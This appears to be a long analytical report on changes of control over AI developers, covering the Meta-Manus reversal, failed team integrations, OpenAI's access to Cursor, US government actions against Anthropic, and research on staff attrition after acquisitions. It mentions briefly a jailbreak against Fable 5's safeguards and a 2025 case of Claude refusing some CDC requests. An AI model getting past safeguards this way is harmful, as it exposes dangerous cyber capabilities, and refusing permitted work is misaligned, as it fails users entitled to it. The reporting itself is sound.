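Meta bought Manus at the end of December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Manus makes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. The company had started in China and moved to Singapore the previous July. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that its annual revenue was by then $100 million and growing by 20 per cent a month.

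Meta said Manus would continue as an independent business, but soon began to build Manus's technology into its own chatbots and into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to ICT Business' *China Blocks Meta Acquisition of Manus*, the Manus staff moved into Meta's Singapore office, and the investors received their money.

China's National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency, opened a security review of Meta's acquisition of Manus in January. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) reports that on 27 April the commission published a single sentence prohibiting foreign investment in Manus and requiring the parties to withdraw from the deal. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) says this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in China's AI sector under rules that took effect in 2021.

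The agency gave no reasons, but lawyers at O'Melveny noticed that it referred to the Manus "project" and did not name a company. They took this as a sign that the regulators were focusing on the business built in China rather than on the Singapore headquarters. If so, founders cannot remove a developer from Chinese regulators' control just by moving its registered office.

The order would have been difficult to enforce directly, because a Chinese agency could not easily enter Meta's offices in California or Singapore and remove anything. Before the ban, the Financial Times reported that China had stopped two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. Meta also earns a great deal from Chinese companies that advertise on its platforms. Either fact might have persuaded the parties to comply.

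On 11 August, more than three months after the order, Manus announced that it would soon be independent again. Some users would lose the data they had created since 29 December, when Meta bought the company. Manus blamed "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions" for the deletion. It also promised new features, so it evidently expected to keep enough of its staff to develop them.

Legal ownership can therefore move back after a sale, and the product can survive the return, but the buyer's staff keep what they learned. Manus's engineers had worked in the same building as Meta's for months and helped to fit their technology into Meta's products. Regulators could order Meta to delete the code, but its staff would still know how the agent worked and why its designers had rejected other approaches, so Meta could rebuild some of it without the files.

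The users had the clearest loss, and they had no say in the sale or its reversal. An authority that wants to undo a transfer can reduce the damage by acting before the two companies combine their staff and data. It could order them to stay separate during its review, as competition authorities sometimes do, though this would delay a deal that might turn out to be harmless.

### Two teams that did not fit

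Suleyman's division, Microsoft AI, later took over a research group called AI Frontiers, and the combination went badly. John Langford, its leader, had founded the group with colleagues inside Microsoft Research after ChatGPT's success. They wanted to give individual researchers with promising ideas enough support to compete with larger teams. Langford left in 2026, after the takeover, and declared the group finished.

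Langford blamed the division's "ex-Inflection leadership". Mint quotes his description of its philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research". Scaling means improving a model mainly by making it larger and training it on more data with more computing power. Langford accepted that this could give Microsoft better models and a more predictable return, but he objected that it left little room for new ideas. He also thought there was plenty of evidence that the division did not want his group.

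Microsoft did not respond publicly, and in September the group's web page still described it as part of Microsoft AI and doing frontier research. Langford may be right that the group as he conceived it is over, even if many of its members still work there. Outsiders have only his account and an anonymous comment from someone who described a similar experience after moving into the division.

Microsoft's leaders had reason to concentrate on large models. The first models from Suleyman's division, in August 2025, fell short of the competition, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence*. In March 2026 Suleyman gave up direct responsibility for Copilot to work on models. The Copilot app then had about 6 million daily users, compared with 440 million for ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman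 ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*. A manager in that position could sensibly decide that exploratory research was no longer a priority, but it was wasteful to move the researchers into his division first and let them discover this afterwards.

In June 2026, Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the three founders of Virtue AI, along with other staff. The start-up tested AI systems for weaknesses and built safeguards for them. *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta hired them to stress-test and improve its safety measures. According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, Li and Song would report to Nat Friedman, an executive in Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, who led a separate research lab.

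By 2 October Meta was letting the team go. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company attributed the split to clashing work styles. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn’t work out as planned," said Meta spokesperson Andy Stone. He added that the company was still working on safety, alignment and the risks of advanced models.

Stone's explanation is too vague to test. A clash of work styles could mean that the newcomers were too slow for a company in a hurry to release products, that they raised objections their managers didn't want to hear, or that there was an ordinary quarrel about hours or authority. Four months is hardly enough for a safety team to learn how a company the size of Meta builds and releases its models, so Meta probably got little lasting benefit. Virtue had also worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and a US government standards agency. Meta never disclosed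 the deal's terms, so it is unclear whether it can still use Virtue's tools.

Neither case can show how often such teams fail to settle in. Journalists reported them because a well-known researcher complained in public and because Meta dismissed people it had only just hired. Teams that settle in at a large company rarely make the news. Windsurf, Manus and xAI also attracted attention for unusual reasons, because the sums were very large or the people famous. There are also too few deals of this kind to average out the differences between them.

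There is also no comparison group. To know how the takeover affected xAI, we would need a similar developer that lost four co-founders and then did not merge. Economists have measured average departure rates after acquisitions across many more companies, and those averages are a better guide to what a new controller should expect. The individual cases are more useful for learning how a transfer can go wrong, including in ways a buyer might not think to check.

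### A purchase that threatened its own supply

SpaceX had months to prepare for its purchase of Cursor. In April 2026 it obtained an option to buy the company for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. It decided in June to buy. The sale closed in August, but two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it intended to cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November.

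OpenAI based its decision on the past behavior of Musk's companies. It said Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years and praised its team. Cursor's staff and product had not changed, but OpenAI no longer trusted the owner.

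OpenAI also refused to supply future models, including Astra, which it was about to release with extra protections because the model could carry out cyberattacks. A change-of-control clause can serve safety by letting a developer reconsider who has access to a powerful model when a customer changes owners. A developer can just as easily use the clause against a competitor, and Musk and Altman had been in court against each other only a few months earlier.

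OpenAI's withdrawal posed little immediate danger to Cursor. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of the traffic from its users, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Customers could still use those models through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic, whose models Cursor used much more, promised additional computing power for them. Losing Anthropic's models as well would have been a far more serious problem for SpaceX.

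OpenAI extended access past 12 November instead of cutting it off, and set no new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, it announced an agreement under which Grok Build, the renamed Cursor, would offer all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited technical progress by the two companies' teams.

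The news site bdnews24.com reports that OpenAI gave no details of the stronger protections it had obtained, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether SpaceX accepted real restrictions or OpenAI just wanted the business. Clubic relays guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI was trying to increase its revenue before going public, and that SpaceX may have hoped to rent computing capacity to OpenAI, as it already did to Anthropic for a reported $1.25 billion a month. Neither company has confirmed either guess.

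Before the sale closed, SpaceX could have asked OpenAI to waive its right to cancel, as buyers often do with an important supplier. Only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic was at stake, so SpaceX may have thought the request was not worth the concessions OpenAI would demand.

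## Government orders against Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice restricted the use of Anthropic's models but left the company's owners, managers and staff in place. In March the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, banned Claude from military work because Anthropic would not permit two uses of it. The military gave itself about six months to replace Claude. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

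### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Department of War awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

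In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two prohibitions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to write an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so a compromise with Anthropic would have broken his rule.

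*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defended both prohibitions. Amodei thought current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, but he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to help make the models more reliable. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A capable model could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and a promise to use Claude lawfully would not have prevented that.

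The government mainly argued that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. According to Common Dreams, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also denied that the department wanted to do either of the things Anthropic feared, and said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. If both sides meant what they said, the prohibitions would rarely have mattered, and the dispute was about who would decide unclear cases.

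In at least one case, the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A commander can hardly wait for a supplier's lawyers during an operation. But Anthropic had trained and tested the models, so it could judge better than the department when they were likely to make mistakes.

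Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might endanger government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since Hegseth was calling Anthropic a danger while treating Claude as essential.

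Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose the designation, so the courts never had to decide whether the Defense Production Act could force a developer to remove a model's safeguards.

### Replacing Claude

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. In letters dated 3 March, his department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It had never before given an American company that designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

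The department's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on department work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In the meantime, the department expected Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, which Anthropic's lawyers called a contradiction. An organisation can distrust a supplier and still need months to replace it, but Hegseth had also said the danger was too urgent for him to hear Anthropic's side first.

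Anthropic agreed to help the Department of War replace it. On 5 March, while American forces were engaged in major combat operations, Amodei (2026) promised in *Where things stand with the Department of War* to provide the models at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government permitted. Without that promise, the department would have had to either run Claude for months without its developers' help or switch it off during a war.

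The department had alternatives to Claude. It announced a deal with OpenAI on the same day as the ban, and Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors accepted his terms. Contractors bore much of the cost of replacing Claude, because Hegseth preferred a "clean break" to the delay and expense of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. Software that a contractor bought from another company may include Claude, and it is unclear whether the ban covers an accounting or personnel tool that supports military work only indirectly. National Law Review's lawyers expected some contractors to drop Anthropic's products entirely so that they could safely certify they were not using them.

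Other parts of the government moved less decisively. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that some of the agencies Anthropic sued had taken no relevant action against it or only interim measures. That does not prove they kept using Claude, since some may never have used it much. The court also found that the Department of War had kept pursuing a contract immediately after the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very close here". While the government was removing Claude from military systems, it was also seeking Anthropic's newest model for other purposes. In late June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a list of companies and agencies, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. In August officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas.

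Anthropic told the appeals court in March that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. By October it said the blacklisting had cost it billions in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Because it was suing, it had reason to stress the damage. The judges who ruled against it noted that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban.

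### The court rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes, which different courts review. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March, early in the case. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

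Lin gave her full judgment on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had denied it a fair hearing, and had misused the statute, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that officials had written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. They had argued that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude after installation, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

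On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that any person might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a supplier could manipulate a product without meaning harm, and that training a model to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. The department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage".

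In 2025, Claude had already refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic fixed the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. But a military user might not have time to wait for a fix, so the majority's concern had some practical basis.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at hostile or deceptive conduct, and that under the majority's reading any contractor who insisted on an unwelcome restriction could become a national security threat. National Law Review's lawyers also worried that, on the majority's reasoning, a software company could be a risk merely because it can push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

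The two courts could disagree about the designations because the statutes use different words. Their findings about the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", while the D.C. Circuit saw only a dispute over a contract term. Evidence that the department had tolerated Anthropic's safety views for years supports the appeals court. But a worry that Claude would refuse military tasks cannot explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and Lin had to judge that wider ban.

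The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, once it was installed. The majority still thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory issue updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Every organisation that uses another developer's model depends on that developer's training in this way, and a new owner who inherits a model depends on training that former managers directed.

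On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Anthropic's victory in California doesn't help contractors much, because the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the designation as binding.

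### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, to defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, wherever they lived and including Anthropic employees, could use either model. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The table, based mainly on Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), shows how customers'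 access changed.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Available to the public | Available to selected partners |
| 12 June | Withdrawn from all customers | Withdrawn from all customers |
| 26 June | Still withdrawn | Approved for about 100 US organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | Government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services | Access restored, with talks continuing on more partners |

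Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the letter. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. If it worked broadly, anyone might have had the abilities that Anthropic reserved for trusted users of Mythos 5. Officials could not be sure at first how broadly it worked, and a short suspension would do less damage than leaving such a tool open to foreign spies.

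Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same ones. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do that too. Anthropic warned that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, the leading developers would have to stop releasing models. It repeated its view that any power to block releases needed a fair process set out in law.

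Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models it had compared, so others could check the claim. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A person close to the company, whom Reuters did not name, said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

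### Was using Fable 5 an export?

Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the resulting worldwide licence requirement unprecedented. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not already have had that power.

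Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. The Harvard Law Review Blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights or code. The government could respond that foreign developers can use large numbers of answers to train a copy. The essay argues that this would probably not be enough, because the rules do not treat sharing finished software as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code behind it.

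The government's legal position was stronger against some of Anthropic's staff. An employee who works directly with the weights has access to the technology itself, so the essay accepts that this is probably a release under the rules. A government that wanted to disrupt a developer could therefore find it easier to exclude its foreign researchers than its foreign customers.

A customer of Anthropic's with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. A week later the government lifted the controls.

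### How access returned

The disruption was limited because customers lost only the two newest models and could fall back on Anthropic's other models, such as Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had also been on the market for only three days, and few businesses can have had time to build important work on it. The loss of Mythos 5 was a bigger problem for the organisations that used it to defend their systems. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies.

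Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 15 June senior staff went to the Commerce Department, where the national cyber director joined them. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, from the controls on Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, which remained under the controls until he withdrew them altogether four days later.

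Meanwhile Anthropic had trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests and blocks them. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.8 would answer the blocked requests instead. But it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding, so Fable 5 was slightly less convenient to use when it returned. The staff who had built Fable 5's original safeguards made the changes.

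Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, technical staff to work alongside its evaluators, and significant computing power for its tests. Lutnick had reserved the right to change the controls if circumstances changed. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, criticizes the two sides for negotiating all this out of public view. Not every promise was new, since Anthropic had already been testing models with the government for nearly two years. Even so, this was soft nationalization in practice, because the government gained more influence over Anthropic's releases without buying a share or passing a law.

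Other developers could see what had happened to Anthropic. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but objected that this should not become the normal procedure.

### Staff reactions

Employees at rival companies took Anthropic's side in the military dispute. On 26 February more than 100 Google workers asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, for similar limits on the military use of Gemini models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). In March a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.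 In June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

There was also some strain inside Anthropic. Somebody leaked an internal post that Amodei had written within hours of the February ban, and he apologised for its tone, saying it had been a difficult day for the company. Whoever leaked it evidently wanted it to be public, but may have been angry with the government, with Amodei or with neither.

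Neither order against Anthropic properly tested John Allard's prediction that coercion would drive important researchers away. He imagined managers who gave in, but Anthropic's managers refused the first order, which gave researchers who cared about the two prohibitions a reason to stay. The managers complied with the June order, but the work that followed strengthened a safeguard, and few safety researchers would resign over that.

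Testing the prediction would require comparing departures from Anthropic before and after each order with departures from its rivals in the same months. Open letters are a poor substitute, because signing one is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a job. They do suggest that Anthropic's staff might have gone to Google or OpenAI, which already employed people who shared their concerns, although OpenAI had just made its own deal with the Pentagon.

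Allard also expected investors to become reluctant to fund a company under government pressure. If the reported valuation was right, that did not happen to Anthropic. Investors may have thought that military work was a small part of its business, or that the company would win in court. They might have reacted differently if the government had demanded seats on the board.

### Why a seizure would be harder

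Fable 5 could return the day after the government lifted its controls because Anthropic still had the weights, the computing power and the people who knew how to run the service. Anthropic had also used the interruption to fix the fault that worried officials. A government can therefore stop a model for a few weeks without losing the ability to restart it, provided it otherwise leaves the developer alone.

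If officials had seized the company, they would have had to ask the same engineers to repair the model under new management. Some would have agreed, but others might have resigned, and the government has few experts to replace them. In June, staff had good reason to expect a quick settlement, because Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and began negotiating within days. Few people change jobs over an interruption they expect to end soon, but a seizure might last for years.

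A longer order would hurt foreign staff most. For two weeks in June, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a government licence to use Mythos 5. If that requirement had become permanent, they could not have done much of their work on the company's best models, however loyal they were, and rivals outside the United States could easily have recruited them.

A seizure would also leave customers more exposed. During the suspension they could use Anthropic's older models, and the military could turn to OpenAI when it stopped using Claude. Both alternatives depended on developers that were still working normally. Anthropic also offered the Department of War engineers to help with the handover, but officials who had seized the company could not count on the same goodwill.

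## Studies of what happens when staff leave

The buyer of an American technology start-up can expect to lose about a third of the start-up's staff in the first year, according to the most detailed study of such purchases. Other researchers have measured the harm caused by departures at German universities in the 1930s and at Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in 2022.

### How many acquired workers leave

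Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, examined about 3,700 purchases made between 1990 and 2011 of high-tech companies less than ten years old. He used quarterly US Census Bureau records that link workers to their employers to follow 230,000 people who joined a buyer when it bought their start-up. He compared them with 1.6 million people the same buyers hired individually in the same year, and matched the two groups by earnings, age and gender.

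In the first year, 34 per cent of the acquired workers left, compared with 12 per cent of the regular hires. Some accounts, including Somers's *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here’s why*, give the first figure as 33 per cent because they rely on an earlier draft. Kim left out the roughly 10 per cent of acquired workers who spent less than two quarters with the buyer. Including them would raise the first-year loss to about 40 per cent.

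The gap narrows with time. Over three years, acquired workers were only about 15 per cent more likely to leave than regular hires. Workers who dislike the new employer seem to realise this quickly and leave, while the rest settle in.

Kim's explanation is that acquired workers, unlike regular hires, did not choose to work for the buyer. To test this, he treated a company as more entrepreneurial if many of the employees who left it before the purchase had moved to other young companies. Acquired workers left at a higher rate when their start-up was more entrepreneurial than the buyer. The same mismatch made almost no difference to how often regular hires left, presumably because they knew what they were joining.

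The best-paid quarter of acquired workers were especially likely to leave. Among regular hires, high earners usually stay longer than their colleagues, so a purchase makes it harder for the buyer to keep the people it probably most wanted.

The census records do not show whether someone resigned or was dismissed. Kim found that acquired workers who left were about as likely to become unemployed as regular hires who left, and that departures were no more common at start-ups with patents, where a buyer might have wanted only the technology. Both results are evidence against mass dismissals but do not rule them out, since a good engineer who loses a job can often find another within weeks. The records also lack job titles, so they do not distinguish researchers from sales staff.

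Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, used more than 30 million résumés to study purchases of venture-backed companies, and also found much higher turnover among acquired staff.

The effect looks smaller among biotechnology inventors. *Acquisitions as catalysts for inventor departures in the biotechnology industry* (2025) matched both companies and inventors, and found that an acquisition made inventors 20 per cent more likely to leave. If 10 in 100 would have left anyway, 12 would leave after an acquisition. Drug development takes years, so inventors may have more reason than software engineers to stay until a project is finished. However, some buyers may not want the project finished. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) notes that a company sometimes makes a "killer acquisition", deliberately reducing the output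 of the business it has bought.

Kim's comparison is useful to a controller deciding whether to keep or replace staff, because the replacements would be regular hires. After the first year, 66 of 100 inherited workers remain, compared with 88 of 100 recruits. Recruits look like the safer choice, but they would have to learn the systems from somebody, and the 66 inherited workers already understand them.

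### What helps people stay

In *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the published version of his research, Kim (2024) finds that acquired workers' turnover was closer to that of regular hires when the workers had spent longer at the start-up, when its founders had stayed, or when the buyer had run it as a separate unit.

A controller cannot change how long people have worked somewhere, but it can try to keep the founders and leave the team alone, though neither is certain to work. Buyers may be more willing to leave a start-up alone when it is already doing well, and people tend to stay at successful companies anyway. Keeping the team separate also makes it harder to supervise, so it suits a buyer who trusts the team more than it suits a regulator who has just found that managers hid test results.

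Kim's 2020 draft also found that buyers got better with experience at keeping the staff of mismatched start-ups, though not at avoiding such start-ups. Each earlier purchase reduced departures after a mismatch by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 60 per cent. A company that had already bought ten start-ups would therefore lose about nine fewer people in every hundred than a first-time buyer. A government taking over its first AI developer would have no such experience.

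Founders need a suitable role as well as an invitation to stay. *Acqui-hires*, a study of companies bought mainly for their staff, found that buyers tended to keep a team together and give its founder a senior post when the team's know-how was disruptive. Founders were more likely to leave early when the way the buyer absorbed the team did not suit the team's know-how.

Some employees who leave become competitors. Kim (2020), in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, found that an acquisition substantially increases the rate at which acquired employees start companies. His explanation is that a new owner may not prioritize their ideas, so they pursue them elsewhere. If a new owner cancels a research project, some of the team will therefore probably continue it outside the company.

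### Retention agreements may only delay departures

Buyers commonly give acquired staff shares that vest over three or four years, the first of them after one year. In Kim's data, the extra departures among high earners do not appear until the second year. He suggests these people may have been waiting for their first large block of shares, though he had no access to their contracts. If so, the shares delayed these departures but did not prevent them.

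Delaying departures by a year may be enough for a handover, but a controller who is counting on the same people to design the next three generations of models needs something that will keep them after the payments end.

Retention agreements are common, but there is little evidence of how well they work. The *2024 M&A Retention Study* (2024), a survey of companies by the consulting firm WTW, reports that buyers have persistent difficulty deciding whom to offer the agreements to and on what terms. WorldatWork's *As M&A Activity Rises, Companies Readjust Retention Awards* gives the number of respondents as nearly 160 and reports that buyers are shortening retention periods and increasingly tying the payments to business results.

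A survey like this cannot show how many people would have stayed without the money. Companies offer agreements to the employees they most want to keep, and rivals often want the same people. If many of those who signed still leave, the agreements might have failed, or even more people might have left without them. To find out, a buyer would have to offer agreements to some key employees and not to others of equal value, and few would take that risk.

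It could be a mistake to tie safety staff's payments to business results, because an engineer whose bonus depends on sales has a reason not to recommend delaying a product. A controller could instead pay safety staff for keeping the monitoring running without gaps.

Legal restrictions can also keep staff from leaving, but apparently reduce productivity. UCLA Anderson Review summarises research by Lee (2025) on mergers in states that readily enforce non-compete clauses. Retention was higher there, but productivity fell sharply, and both effects were stronger in very competitive industries. Lee had no access to the contracts and assumed that workers in those states were likely to have signed such clauses.

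People who cannot easily leave may stop putting in effort, much as John Allard predicted of engineers under government pressure. Noncompete clauses may also keep people who are a poor fit and would otherwise have left. A buyer might accept either outcome to keep staff from joining a rival. An owner of OpenAI or Anthropic could not rely on such clauses, because both companies are based in California.

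### Losing scientists and losing buildings

A departure rate counts every departure equally, so some researchers have measured what happens to the people left behind. Kim cites work by Jaravel, Petkova and Bell on teams of inventors, and by Choi and colleagues on founding teams. Both studies used premature deaths, which a team's performance is unlikely to cause, and found that losing one member caused a large and lasting decline in the others' results.

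In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) asked whether research suffers more from losing people or facilities. This is hard to tell from ordinary records, because good departments attract both good scientists and money for laboratories. If a department declines and its scientists leave, either could have caused the other.

Waldinger studied two shocks to German university science departments that had little to do with their scientific prospects. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable, so some departments lost many of their best people while others lost nobody. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed some university buildings and missed others. Waldinger compared the later output of departments with large and small losses.

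| Loss | Fall in output in the short run | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent of a department's scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | Output stayed lower |
| 10 per cent of its facilities | 0.05 standard deviations | Output recovered |

Measured in standard deviations, which show how widely output normally varies, losing a tenth of the scientists reduced output four times as much as losing a tenth of the facilities. The bombed departments had recovered by the early 1960s, but the effect of the dismissals was still visible around 1980, almost half a century after they began.

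Losing leading scientists did the most harm, partly because they had attracted other good researchers. A department might fill the post and still become less attractive to the next generation. A controller who loses a famous head of research could face the same problem, because people who wanted to work with that person would apply elsewhere.

German departments also had unusual difficulty replacing people, because the dismissals removed scientists from the whole country at once and few foreigners would have wanted to move to Nazi Germany. A well-funded AI developer can recruit from its rivals, as xAI did after most of its co-founders left, so its losses may not last as long.

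Physics in the 1930s also needed much less equipment than it does now. Modern experiments depend on machines such as particle accelerators, so losing the facilities might do more harm today. AI research depends at least as heavily on equipment. A developer that lost its data centre would have to stop training large models immediately, however good its researchers were. But it could rent or buy other chips, just as the universities could rebuild. A developer with money can replace equipment faster than it can replace a group of people who have learned to work together.

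The war in Ukraine has driven scientists abroad and damaged universities. *War and Science in Ukraine*, by Ganguli and Waldinger, estimates that Ukrainian scientists' output of research papers fell by about 10 per cent. About 5 per cent of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation, and 22 per cent of the top universities had suffered physical destruction. Joint work with Russian scientists also fell by more than 40 per cent. Because these changes happened together, the overall fall in output cannot show how much each contributed.

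### Twitter after the takeover

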